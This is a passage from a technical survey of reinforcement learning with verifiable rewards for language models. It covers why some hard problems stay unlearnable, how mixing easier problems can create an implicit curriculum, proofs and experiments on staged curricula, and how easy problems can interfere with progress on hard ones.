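A mixed group gives nonzero advantages, but the model may still improve very little. Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied this in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* by following individual mathematics problems through GRPO training. They called a problem hard if the base model's success rate was below 10%. They called a hard problem "unlearnable" if the model produced at least one correct rollout during training but still solved the problem in fewer than 10% of 32 attempts after its validation score had stopped rising.

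They trained each of three models three times. The table shows the share of hard problems that had no correct rollout in at least one run, the share that were learnable in all three runs, and the share that were unlearnable in all three.

| Model | No correct rollout | Learnable | Unlearnable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24% | 26% | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38% | 32% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47% | 14% | 17% |

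Chen and colleagues tested the simplest explanation, that the unlearnable problems had too few successes, by putting exactly one correct rollout in every group of eight and replaying an old one when the model had produced none. This slowed learning on the learnable problems, but the gap between them and the unlearnable ones remained. Training on the unlearnable problems alone, with 64 rollouts per group, also did little to help. The same was true of looser clipping, removing the penalty for diverging from the reference model, and SFT on correct answers from a larger model. When GPT-5 broke the problems into subproblems, the model learned the subproblems easily but improved little on the originals.

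Their own explanation is that the model represents these problems badly. For each problem, they averaged the gradients of its correct rollouts and measured how closely the average aligned with the gradients of other problems. The unlearnable problems were outliers, so training on other problems should do little to help the model learn them.

GPT-5-mini also graded the reasoning in their correct rollouts as worse. In one example, the model had to find the volume of a region in space. It described the region as a square with an area of 256, multiplied by 1/8 without justification, and got the correct answer, 32. Rewarding that rollout reinforces steps that will fail on other problems. In terms of the gradient gap, the advantages are nonzero, but the update direction is of little use for them. Lucky answers are probably not the whole explanation, since SFT on the larger model's solutions also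 failed. However, that test used only 200 unlearnable problems and selected solutions by their final answers.

"Unlearnable" is too strong a word for these problems, because a model can still improve on them slowly. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B five more times and tracked the same groups of problems. In the run they report in most detail, the success rate on the unlearnable problems rose by 4 percentage points per 100 steps, compared with 11 for the learnable ones and 38 for the easy ones. Their setup differed from the original, notably by limiting training responses to 1,024 tokens instead of 5,120, so the exact rates may not carry over.

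They also found a flaw in the gradient comparison. Averaging over fewer rollouts leaves more noise, which makes gradients look less alike, and the unlearnable problems had a median of 8 correct rollouts, compared with 65 for the easy ones. Before they used equal numbers of correct rollouts, the gradients of easy problems were 2.3 times as similar to one another as those of unlearnable problems. With 11 correct rollouts for every problem, the ratio fell to 1.5, though fewer than half of the unlearnable problems had enough correct rollouts to be included.

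The scarcity of mixed groups explains some of the difference, since an unlearnable problem had about 2.1 per run and a learnable one 3.1. However, 22% of the unlearnable problems had at least as many mixed groups as the average learnable problem and still improved slowly. Chakma and colleagues consider the cause unresolved. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) propose lazy training as an explanation, in which the model stays so close to the base model's representations that it adapts slowly to hard problems.

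### Telling the causes apart in a run

The first check is to save a copy of the model and sample far more rollouts on the problems that seem stuck. Eight failures in a row are weak evidence, because the success rate could still be as high as 31% (at 95% confidence). After 128 failures the limit is 2.3%, and after 1,000 it is 0.3%. Chakma and colleagues had 218 hard problems that earned no reward in at least one of their five runs, but 128 later attempts at each produced at least one success on 116 of them. Counting the rollouts that hit the length limit also helps, since those problems may only need a longer limit. If entropy rises with an exploration aid but the number of problems solved at least once does not, the aid is probably adding only noise.

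A developer also needs to track each problem's success rate over time, because an average can hide complete failure on half the data, as it did in the graph experiment. The record should include groups in which every response received the same reward, which some recipes discard before the update. It should also cover the whole run, since the last ten steps of one run by Chakma and colleagues included only 60 of the 156 unlearnable problems.

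Small samples make labels for individual problems unreliable. When Chakma and colleagues modeled two separate evaluations of the same model, the two lists of hard problems shared 63% of their combined entries with 8 rollouts per problem and 73% with 16. Reaching 80% took about 40 rollouts, and they project that 90% would take about 242.

If the model sometimes succeeds but its success rate hardly moves, someone has to read the rewarded solutions or have a strong model grade their reasoning. If the reasoning is unsound, the verifier is rewarding lucky answers, and more rollouts of the same kind are unlikely to help. If the reasoning is sound and mixed groups are frequent, the more likely causes are lazy training and interference from the other problems in the training set.

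## When does progress on easier problems make harder ones learnable?

Training on easier problems can raise a model's success rate on harder ones above zero, after which the harder problems also provide a learning signal. For example, in Prakash and Buvanesh's graph experiment, a model learned to search ten long branches only after smaller graphs were added to the training set. In *On the Learning Dynamics of RLVR at the Edge of Competence*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) work out mathematically when this should happen. They predict that a model should progress steadily from each level to the next if the training problems cover difficulty in small steps, but that training should stall at each large gap in difficulty and then improve suddenly.

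The version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML has a new title, *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*. "Implicit curriculum" means that the model learns easier problems before harder ones, although nobody has put them in that order.

### A task where only the length varies

The task is to track a state through a series of operations. There are $d$ possible states, and each operation maps every state to a next state. The prompt lists $L$ different operations, where $L$ is called the horizon. The model starts from a given state and writes the state after each operation. The verifier checks only the final state, and the reward is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

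The hard part is finding the right operation for each position in the solution. Each operation in the prompt has a label, and a hidden rule determines which label goes with each position. Learning the task means learning this rule, since it is the same in every problem, regardless of length.

The theorems assume that the operations form a non-abelian simple group, so the order in which they are applied matters. If order did not matter, as with addition, a model could apply the operations in the wrong order and still reach the right final state.

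The model is a transformer with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. At each step, the attention layer gives every operation in the prompt a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and passes the weighted mixture to the feed-forward layer, which applies it to the current state. Huang and colleagues fix the feed-forward layer in advance so that it carries out a single operation almost perfectly when it receives that operation alone. The model therefore starts with the one-step skill, and reinforcement learning trains only the attention layer. They use REINFORCE and divide each problem's gradient by the problem's length.

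### Training on a single horizon

At the start of training, the attention layer spreads its weight evenly, so the feed-forward layer receives only a $1/L$ share of the operation it needs. If the right operation has attention weight $a$, the probability of the right next state is proportional to $d^{Ca}$, where the constant $C$ measures how strongly the frozen layer responds to an operation. On the same scale, each state that none of the listed operations leads to gets about 1, and there are nearly $d$ of them. The right state therefore gets a substantial probability only if $a$ is at least about $1/C$. Since $a = 1/L$ at the start, the horizon $L$ can then be at most about $C$.

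For example, with $d = 1{,}000$ and $C = 5$, the untrained model gets each step right 17% of the time when the prompt has five operations. With 15 operations, that falls to 0.9%, and the chance of getting all 15 steps right is roughly $10^{-31}$.

Huang and colleagues prove that training on a single horizon $L$ succeeds for any $L$ from 2 to $C$, which they call the critical horizon. The success rate approaches 1 as $d$ grows, the number of updates grows only as a power of $d$, and attention concentrates on the right operation at every step. For $L$ above $2C$, they prove that the largest entry of the initial gradient is at most about $d^{-\Omega(L)}$, so it shrinks exponentially as the horizon grows. The theorems do not cover horizons between $C$ and $2C$.

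Beyond the critical horizon, about one rollout in $d$ still earns the reward, because a model that has made a mistake can reach the right final state by luck. The factor $p(1-p)$ in the identity $\nabla p = p(1-p)(g^+ - g^-)$ is then about $1/d$, but the whole gradient is far smaller, so the gradient gap $g^+ - g^-$ must also be small. This is because lucky rollouts contain hardly more right steps than wrong rollouts do, which makes the average update direction almost the same for both. The lucky successes therefore hold almost no information about how to do the task, although a developer who saw one in a thousand attempts could easily conclude that the model was close to learning it.

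SFT on the same task does not have this problem. It gives the model the correct current state at every step and raises the probability of the correct next one, so a mistake at step 3 does not affect the signal at step 4, and the gradient contains no long product of probabilities. Huang and colleagues prove that SFT learns horizons beyond the critical one, up to a power of $\log d$. The part of their bound on the number of updates that depends strongly on the horizon grows in proportion to it. But unlike RLVR, SFT needs every intermediate state of a correct solution. The comparison is therefore between feedback at each step and feedback at the end, and a reliable process reward would presumably help in the same way as SFT.

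### Mixing horizons

A model that cannot learn long-horizon problems on their own may learn them when shorter ones are mixed into training. Huang and colleagues study training sets with equal numbers of problems at horizons $L_1, RL_1, R^2L_1, \ldots, L_{\max}$, where $R$ is the ratio between neighboring horizons. The model can learn the shortest horizon, $L_1 = C$, from scratch. They call a horizon visible once its success rate reaches 1% and mastered once it reaches 99%. The plateau is the time between mastering one horizon and the next becoming visible.

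If $R$ is large, the length of the plateau, leaving out logarithmic factors, is

$$\frac{L_{\max}}{\eta}\, d^{\,C-1}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If $R$ is moderate, it is at most

$$\frac{L_{\max}}{\eta}\, d^{\,\frac{RC}{R+C}-1}$$

With $C = 5$, the exponent of $d$ is 4 in the first formula. In the second, it is 0.4 for $R = 2$, 0.9 for $R = 3$ and 1.9 for $R = 7$. Smaller ratios require more levels to cover the same range, but the number of levels grows only with the logarithm of the longest horizon, so the total time is still much shorter. In both cases, the rise from 1% to 99% takes at most about $L_{\max}/\eta$ times the length of the new horizon. When $R$ is large, this rise is brief compared with the plateau, so it looks like a sudden jump. Huang and colleagues compare this jump to grokking in supervised learning, where a network's performance on new examples stays flat for a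 long time and then abruptly improves.

In this theory, large gaps in the difficulty spectrum delay learning, but the model still learns the longest horizon in a number of updates polynomial in $d$. If the training set has only long problems, the initial gradient is exponentially small, which all but prevents learning.

"Large" here means that $R$ grows without limit as $d$ grows, which is when the first formula applies. The second applies when $R$ stays constant. A ratio of 7 is a constant, so it strictly belongs to the second case, though the plateau can be longer than with a ratio of 3. The theorems don't specify a ratio at which a real training set becomes too uneven.

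### Why the size of the gap matters

Let $D$ be the margin at each step, meaning the probability of the right next state minus the probability of an unrelated one. Huang and colleagues show that once the attention has begun to concentrate, the success rate at horizon $L$ is about $D^L$, plus $1/d$ for luck. The gradient on the attention score is proportional to

$$D^L(1-D)$$

The chain rule roughly explains why. The derivative of $D^L$ is $L D^{L-1}$ times the derivative of $D$. The derivative of $D$ is roughly proportional to $D(1-D)$, because the function that turns scores into probabilities changes little when the probability is near 0 or 1. Dividing by the length removes the factor $L$.

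| Margin *D* | Success, *L* = 5 | Gradient factor, *L* = 5 | Success, *L* = 45 | Gradient factor, *L* = 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 0.016 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.059 | 0.9% | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.0095 | 64% | 0.0064 |

At a margin of 0.5, the 5-step problems provide nearly all of the signal. At 0.9, they still provide almost 70 times as much as the 45-step problems, and at 0.99 the two provide similar amounts. For any horizon of five steps or more, the factor is largest when the success rate is between 37% and 40%. This range gives "edge of competence" a concrete meaning within the model. Huang and colleagues wanted to explain an earlier experimental finding that RLVR adds the most at that edge.

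The handover is harder than the table suggests, because the table gives both horizons the same $D$, while in the paper $D$ also depends on $L$. Training raises a score $q$ for the right operation while the scores of the others barely change. The attention weight on the right operation is then about $e^q/(e^q + L - 1)$, which is lower for a longer list. So $q$ has to rise well past the point where the model is nearly perfect at a short horizon before the model becomes competent at a long one.

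During that time, only the gradient from the short problems can raise $q$, and its factor $1-D$ keeps shrinking. How far it shrinks depends on the gap. The next table continues the example with $d = 1{,}000$ and $C = 5$, and shows the state of the 5-step problems when the next horizon reaches 1% success.

| Next horizon | Ratio *R* | 1 − *D* on 5-step problems | Groups of 8 on 5-step problems that still contain a failure |
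|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.003 | 1 in 10 |
| 15 | 3 | 0.00002 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 35 | 7 | 0.000000006 | 1 in 4 million |

With a next horizon of 10, the short problems still provide a training signal when the longer ones become learnable, and for a while both push $q$ in the same direction. Huang and colleagues compare this to a relay, in which each mastered level passes a useful signal to the next. With a next horizon of 35, the signal from the short problems has almost disappeared before the long ones provide any. The reward stays flat while the attention slowly sharpens, then jumps when $q$ is high enough for the long problems to supply the signal.

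### Experiments with a small model and with multiplication

In the first experiments, Huang and colleagues trained a small model close to the one in the theory, with 96 states. They taught the feed-forward layer the one-step operation by supervised learning, froze it, and trained the attention with REINFORCE. When they trained on one horizon at a time, the model reached nearly perfect success at 5 steps, while the reward for 15 and 45 steps stayed almost flat.

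They then trained on two mixtures of problems. With horizons of 5, 15 and 45 steps, progress on the shorter problems led to progress on the longer ones. With horizons of only 5 and 35, success on the 35-step problems stayed near zero throughout. The most likely cause is the missing middle level. The second mixture's longest problems were shorter than the first's and made up a larger share of each batch, so neither their length nor a lack of them explains the difference.

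The other experiments trained language models to multiply two $N$-digit numbers, a task that gets harder as $N$ grows. The verifier accepted only the exact product. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO for 1,000 steps, using eight rollouts per problem and no penalty for drifting from the base model. Every 25 steps, they tested the model on 200 new problems at each length.

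Training on numbers of a single length worked up to a limit that depended on the model. The smaller model passed 90% accuracy within 100 steps when trained on 3-digit or 4-digit numbers, and it also improved at neighboring lengths. When trained on 5-digit numbers alone, it still had zero accuracy after 1,000 steps. For this model, 4-digit problems were probably better practice for 5-digit multiplication than 5-digit problems were. The larger model learned from 4-, 5- or 6-digit numbers alone, and what it learned carried over to numbers of up to 9 digits.

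Huang and colleagues also trained each model on two mixtures of lengths.

| Model | Lengths with small gaps | Lengths with large gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3, 6, 9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4, 6, 10 | 4, 10, 18 |

When the gaps between lengths were small, each length began to improve shortly after the one below it had made substantial progress, and the longest one in the mixture eventually reached nontrivial accuracy. When the gaps were large, a long plateau separated one length from the next, and accuracy on the longest one stayed at zero through the end of training.

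The comparison is cleaner for the smaller model, because both of its mixtures end at 9 digits. For the larger model, the mixture with large gaps also contains much harder problems. Multiplying two 18-digit numbers by the school method takes 324 single-digit products, compared with 100 for two 10-digit numbers, and each response had to fit within 8,192 tokens. The larger model might have failed on 18 digits even if the mixture had included every length in between.

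The number of single-digit products also gives a rough measure of the gaps between lengths. In the mixture of 4, 6 and 10 digits, which worked, this number grows by a factor of at most 2.8 between neighboring lengths. It grows by a factor of 4 from 3 to 6 digits in the mixture of 3, 6 and 9 digits, where learning stalled. The runs used different models, so they don't establish a general threshold, but they suggest that a gap can be too large at ratios well below 7.

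### Where the theory and real training differ

Huang and colleagues' runs with large gaps showed the plateau that the theory predicts for the longest problems, but none showed the jump that should follow it. A plateau that lasts until the end of training is consistent with the theory, but also with a model that would never have learned those problems. They cite work on coding tasks in which success did jump after a long plateau.

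The jump may never come, partly because the theory uses exact expected gradients. In the theory, a plateau ends because problems with a success rate just below 1 still provide a tiny gradient, which the model follows for as long as necessary. A real run estimates the gradient from a limited number of rollouts. In the example with horizons of 5 and 35, only one group in four million on the 5-step problems would contain a failure by the end of the plateau, and GRPO learns nothing from a group without a failure. In practice the signal would disappear and the plateau could become permanent. Finite sampling therefore makes large gaps worse than the theorems suggest. It has less effect on small gaps, where groups with both successes and failures are still common when the next horizon becomes learnable.

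The small-model experiments also differ from the theorems in their choice of operations. They use addition on a cycle of 96 numbers, where order does not matter, a case the theorems exclude. A model that picked five times at random from a list of five operations would use each exactly once about 3.8% of the time. With addition, all of those rollouts earn the reward, whereas if order mattered, only one selection in 3,125 would follow the intended sequence. Huang and colleagues consider the effect of such shortcuts mild at five steps or more. Their attention measurements partly support this, because after training on 5-step problems, attention pointed to the right operation at most steps, which would not happen if the model had learned to use an arbitrary order. But the shortcut could still have made the shortest horizon easier to start learning than in the theory.

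A more serious limitation is that the setup guarantees transfer. The hidden rule is the same at every length, and the model already knows how to apply an operation. Only the single score $q$ is left to learn, and whatever raises it for short problems raises it for long ones too. Training on easy problems can be too weak to help with hard ones, but it can't teach the model anything that makes them harder to solve, whereas with a real model it sometimes does.

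Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they vary only problem length. Harder problems in real training sets may require rarer skills or come from an unfamiliar context, and their analysis does not cover planning or search. In Prakash and Buvanesh's experiment, for instance, some of the easier graphs did not help because the model could solve them without a full search.

Success rates can hide such differences. The hard problems that Chen and colleagues called unlearnable started in the same range of success rates as the learnable ones but improved more slowly, which suggests that difficulty is not a single scale. The size of the slower group is uncertain, since Chakma and colleagues found that it contained from 74 to 228 problems depending on the rule for combining several runs.

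Tasks also differ in how much their difficulty levels have in common. *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026) measures how training on a task's hardest level affects performance on the levels below it. The effect was strongly positive for Sudoku but much weaker for iGSM, a set of synthetic grade-school mathematics problems, and KodCode, a set of programming problems. This is transfer from hard to easy, the reverse of a relay, but it tests the same assumption that all levels train one shared skill. On Sudoku, a schedule that moved on to ever harder puzzles maintained performance on the easier ones, while on the other two tasks the model needed to keep practicing earlier levels.

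### A proof that easy examples are necessary

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, reach a similar conclusion about easy problems using a different task. The prompt lists the links of two separate chains of $n$ points each, in no particular order, and gives a starting point on one of them. The model must name the last point of that chain. It may write any number of intermediate points first, and the rollout ends when it writes the last point of either chain. The reward depends only on which last point it wrote.

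Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve this task in a single step for chains of every length, so it has to write out intermediate points. The reward does not favor the direct route, which follows one link after another, because a model that moves back and forth along the right chain also reaches the correct end eventually. Ran-Milo and colleagues ask whether training still finds the direct route.

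If a fixed share $c$ of the training problems start within a constant number of links from the end of the chain, the model provably learns to take the correct next link with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ after a training time of order $n^2/(c\,\varepsilon^2)$. This holds from any starting point, including ones farther from the end than any in training. If every training problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behavior barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with $n$. The proofs assume that the untrained model already slightly prefers forward steps over backward ones and sometimes jumps to the other chain.

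Those jumps explain why the model learns nothing from long problems. When it starts far from the correct end, it is almost certain to jump before getting there. Once it has jumped to a distant point, symmetry makes it equally likely to finish at either end, so the result no longer depends on what it did before. When the model starts close to the correct end, it often gets there before any jump, and then a forward step makes success more likely.

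The success rate on the long problems is therefore close to one half, where $p(1-p)$ is largest. A filter based on success rates would select these problems, yet their gradient is exponentially small. The gradient gap is close to zero, as it is for the lucky guesses beyond Huang and colleagues' critical horizon. A success rate near one half is a good sign only if correct rollouts differ from wrong ones in some useful way, and they may not on questions with two possible answers.

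Ran-Milo and colleagues' positive theorem guarantees learning in polynomial time for training sets that contain only very easy and very hard problems. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' result, in which a model also learns in polynomial time from the large-gap mixture, but far more slowly than from the smooth one. Ran-Milo and colleagues do not compare learning speed with and without the gap. They regard the absence of intermediate problems as a by-product of the proof, and their model also learned when they included such problems.

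They tested the idea by giving language models sets of arithmetic equations in which some variables depend on others. A problem's complexity measures how much reasoning it takes to find the requested value. They trained two models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and one they had pretrained on worked solutions to simpler problems of the same kind, then tested both on hard problems only.

| Model | Complexity of training problems | Complexity of test problems | Accuracy |
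|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15 only | 15 | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1 to 15 | 15 | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1 to 10 | 15 | 91.6% |
| Pretrained on the task | 20 only | 20 | 43.2% |
| Pretrained on the task | 1 to 20 | 20 | 84.8% |
| Pretrained on the task | 1 to 17 | 20 | 78.7% |

Both models did worst when trained on exactly the kind of problem in the test. Qwen did much better even after training on nothing above complexity 10. A mixture is also more varied than a single level, so Ran-Milo and colleagues ran another comparison with the same number of different levels, share of the hardest problems and amount of training. Including simple problems still helped substantially.

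The experiments match the theory imperfectly. The paper describes training on hard problems alone as a complete failure to generalize, but the 52.9% result is far from the theorem's prediction that the model barely changes. The theorem also allows a training set of only easy problems, whereas in the experiments a model trained only on very simple problems failed on the hard ones. A real model apparently needs to practice on problems long enough to require the full procedure, while the single-layer model in the proof does not.

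### Working through the levels in stages

Huang and colleagues, like Ran-Milo and colleagues, study training on a single mixture of problems. *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead analyzes training in explicit stages. Suppose a correct solution requires $k$ choices in a row, with about $d$ options each time. A model that chooses at random finds the solution with probability of order $d^{-(k+1)}$, where the extra choice is the decision to stop. If it can instead learn one choice at a time, it does $k+1$ small searches, and the total number of samples is the sum of what each search needs rather than the product.

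The main example from Bu and colleagues is a parity problem. The input is a string of $d$ bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones at $k$ secret positions is odd or even. The model has to learn the positions. Bu and colleagues prove that plain gradient training on the final answer alone needs at least about $d^{2k+2}$ samples, while training in stages needs at most about $(k+1)d^2$. The squares arise because an answer based on a wrong position is still right half the time, so the model has to detect a small difference in success rate. The number of samples this takes grows with the inverse square of the difference.

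One kind of curriculum increases the depth, so that the model first learns to give the parity of the first secret position, then of the first two, and so on. The other starts with most of a correct solution as a hint and gradually shortens the hint. In a small test with 8 bits and 3 secret positions, the model learned the task from 76 samples with either curriculum, but needed about 1.6 million with direct training.

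The exponential saving comes from extra information. In the theorem, the verifier for the curricula can check the answer to each shorter subtask as well as the full problem, and the hints come from a correct solution. Huang and colleagues' mixtures need neither, since their short problems are complete problems with their own answers. If a training set has no natural short versions of its hard problems, someone has to create the subtasks or supply worked solutions.

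Bu and colleagues found much smaller gains on standard tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH, Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target), and Blocksworld (planning how to stack blocks).

| Training | Countdown pass@1 | MATH pass@1 | Blocksworld pass@1 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 37.2% |
| GRPO without a curriculum | 5.2% | 7.0% | 1.9% | 4.7% | 50.1% |
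| Increasing depth | 9.4% | 9.0% | 0.8% | 6.4% | 52.3% |
| Decreasing hints | 9.4% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% | 52.1% |

Both curricula beat ordinary GRPO on average, but by only about two percentage points, and each scored below it on one task at pass@1. On Blocksworld, decreasing hints left pass@256 at 12.4%, slightly below the base model's 13.7%. Bu and colleagues conclude that which curriculum works better depends on the structure of the task.

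The absolute scores are also puzzlingly low. The untrained model's pass@8 on MATH was 4.8% here, whereas in the *VeriGate* experiments an untrained Qwen2.5-Instruct model of the same size solved 54% of its MATH training problems at least once in eight attempts. The prompts, answer formats or problem selection must have been very different, and each method may have taught the model, in part, how to give its answer in an acceptable form.

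The theory's exponential advantage is over training on only the hardest problems, so the small gains are still compatible with it if the ordinary GRPO run also included problems of many difficulties. That run would then have had easy problems to start from, and an explicit schedule could only have sped up its progress to harder ones.

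## When does training on easier problems hold harder ones back?

Most experiments in which easier problems helped used one task at several levels of difficulty. Real training sets mix many topics and methods, and in some studies of such sets, easier problems slowed or capped progress on harder ones. This is a form of interference, in which training on some problems lowers the success rate on others or slows its rise. These studies mostly used mathematics problems and language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

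### Ray interference

All problems in a training set change the same parameters, and a problem's effect on them depends on how often the model already solves it. Schaul and colleagues (2019) described how this combination can favor what the model already does well, an effect they called ray interference. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) summarizes their result for contextual bandits, which are simple problems with one decision per situation. The model excelled in some situations and got worse in others.

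The policy gradient shows how this can happen. Suppose a batch contains an easy problem with success rate $p_1$ and a hard one with success rate $p_2$, and let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be their gradient gaps. The gradient gap is the gradient of the log-odds, so a plain policy-gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the hard problem's log-odds by about

$$\eta\left[\,p_2(1-p_2)\,\|h_2\|^2 + p_1(1-p_1)\,h_1\cdot h_2\,\right]$$

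The first term is the hard problem's effect on itself, which is never negative. The second is the easy problem's effect on the hard one, which is positive if the two gaps point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposite directions.

With $p_1 = 0.3$ and $p_2 = 0.005$, the easy problem's factor is 0.21 and the hard problem's is 0.005. For gaps of equal length, the hard problem's success rate falls if the cosine of the angle between them is below −0.024, which is a very slight conflict. (With GRPO in groups of eight, the threshold is about −0.03.) A cosine of +0.024 would instead double the hard problem's progress, so sharing parameters can produce either transfer or interference.

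The calculation also suggests that the harm should fade. Once the model solves the easy problem 99.5% of the time, the two factors are equal and a slight conflict no longer matters. But by then the hard problem's success rate may have dropped so low that small groups of attempts almost never include a success.

### Adding easy problems to a hard training set

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 hard mathematics problems, alone or together with easy ones. The base model had failed all 128 attempts at each hard problem but solved the easy ones about 30% of the time. The table shows results on the hard problems and on two school competitions, AIME and HMMT.

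| Training set | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |

The base model's successes on these problems are consistent with how Qu and colleagues chose them, because a model with a success rate of 0.6% fails 128 times in a row about half the time. The 33% in the second row is harder to reconcile with the paper's statement that long training earned some reward on only about 6% of the hard problems. The difference may be partly because the evaluation allowed twice as many tokens as the training.

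The easy problems improved results on AIME. Qu and colleagues note that the easy set overlaps in difficulty with the competitions. On the hard set, the same problems reduced pass@1 from 13.6% to 2.2%, a drop that a developer who looked only at AIME would miss.

Increasing the number of easy problems from 256 to 1,000 lowered pass@1 on the hard set by almost three quarters but left pass@16 about the same. If every hard problem had a success rate of 2.2%, pass@16 would be about 30%, so the observed 25% means the successes were spread thinly over many problems. The extra easy problems seem to have kept the model from becoming reliable on hard problems, without reducing how many it could solve occasionally.

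Pass@32 on the hard set rose faster at first when training included easy problems as well, but then leveled off, while the model that trained only on hard problems kept improving. When Qu and colleagues used still easier problems, with a success rate of about 60%, the model solved even fewer hard ones.

Adding easy problems also leaves a smaller share of each batch for hard ones, which would slow learning even without any conflict. This probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because when the training set also included the hard problems with the start of a human solution attached, adding 1,000 easy problems lowered pass@1 on the original hard problems only from 15.5% to 14.0%.

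Qu and colleagues also trained on just two problems, one easy and one hard. With the hard problem alone, the reward often stayed at zero until one lucky success, after which the model learned quickly. Adding an easy problem on an unrelated subject made learning the hard one much slower. They then tried a related easy problem that the base model solved about as often as the unrelated one, so the comparison held difficulty constant.

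According to the paper's main text, the related problem slightly sped up learning on the hard problem, but according to a figure caption, learning was much slower than with the hard problem alone. Either way, the related problem hurt learning less than the unrelated one did. The test used only a few problems and measured relatedness by how similar their wording was, so the result is suggestive at best.

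### Averages that hide the hardest problems

In a typical run described in an earlier version of *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, the share of problems that the model failed in all 16 attempts fell at first, then rose again. After step 150, these problems included some that the base model could solve. The share that the model solved in every attempt rose steadily, so the average reward kept improving even as the model lost the ability to solve some problems.

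Noukhovitch (2026), in *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, found a related pattern on problems outside the training set. He tracked a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model's performance on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 as it trained on mathematics in the Olmo 3.1 RL-Zero run. He labeled a problem hard if the initial model failed all 32 attempts, and divided the rest evenly into medium and easy. The initial success rates were 0% on hard problems, 3.8% on medium and 22.7% on easy. The easy problems improved the most by far, and at the end of training the model still failed all 32 attempts on most of the hard ones.

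In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the base model solved 20 of 30 test problems at least once in 64 attempts. After RLVR it solved 19, having lost one and gained none.

Noukhovitch calls the pattern the Matthew effect, after the saying that the rich get richer. It could arise without any interference between problems. If training raised every problem's log-odds by 2, a success rate of 22.7% would become 68%, and 3.8% would become 23%. A success rate of 0.03% would become only 0.2%, and the model would still fail 32 attempts in a row 93% of the time. Equal progress in log-odds would look unequal in a plot of success rates. When a trained model can no longer solve problems that the base model could, that is better evidence of interference, because an equal rise in log-odds would not cause it.

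### Losing the base model's solutions

Nguyen, La and colleagues looked for interference more directly. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Before training, they sampled four solutions to each problem from the base model to track how the probability of these solutions changed as training progressed.

They start from a formula for a single update. If the update uses solution $y$ to problem $x$, with advantage $A$, it changes the log-probability of solution $y'$ to another problem $x'$ by about

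$$\eta\,A\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')$$

The dot product measures how much the two solutions affect each other. Calculating it for every pair would take too much compute, so Nguyen and colleagues measured the change in log-probability instead.

As training went on, the base model's correct solutions became less probable, and each update had a larger effect on problems outside its batch. Pass@1, averaged over four benchmarks, rose steadily, but pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps and kept falling. In comparisons of earlier and later versions of the model, larger drops in the probability of correct solutions were associated with larger drops in pass@128.

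A correct solution can become less probable without the model getting worse at the problem. If the base model can solve it in four ways and training favors one of them, the success rate may rise while the other three solutions become less probable. The fall in pass@256 is stronger evidence that the model got worse. The model did not train on the benchmark problems, so any loss on them must come from training on other problems.

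It is less clear that the easy training problems caused the loss. Nguyen and colleagues argue that they did, because the model finds successes mainly on problems it already solves often and then applies the strategies it learned there to other problems, an effect they call winner-take-all. Their method, which trains only on problems with a low success rate, improved pass@k throughout training for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, whereas ordinary GRPO lowered it. But the method also includes a penalty meant to preserve earlier behavior, which could account for some of the improvement.

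### Primacy bias and lazy training

Nguyen and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, propose in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* that the cause lies in what the model learned before RLVR. Primacy bias is the tendency to keep relying on what one learned first.

The first experiment used a small image classifier, because researchers could control everything it learned. They trained it to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and made some digits much rarer than others, to stand in for hard problems. The frequency of the $i$-th most common digit was proportional to $i^{-\beta}$. With $\beta = 1.2$, the most common digit makes up 41% of the images and the rarest 2.6%. They then trained the classifier further with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for the right digit.

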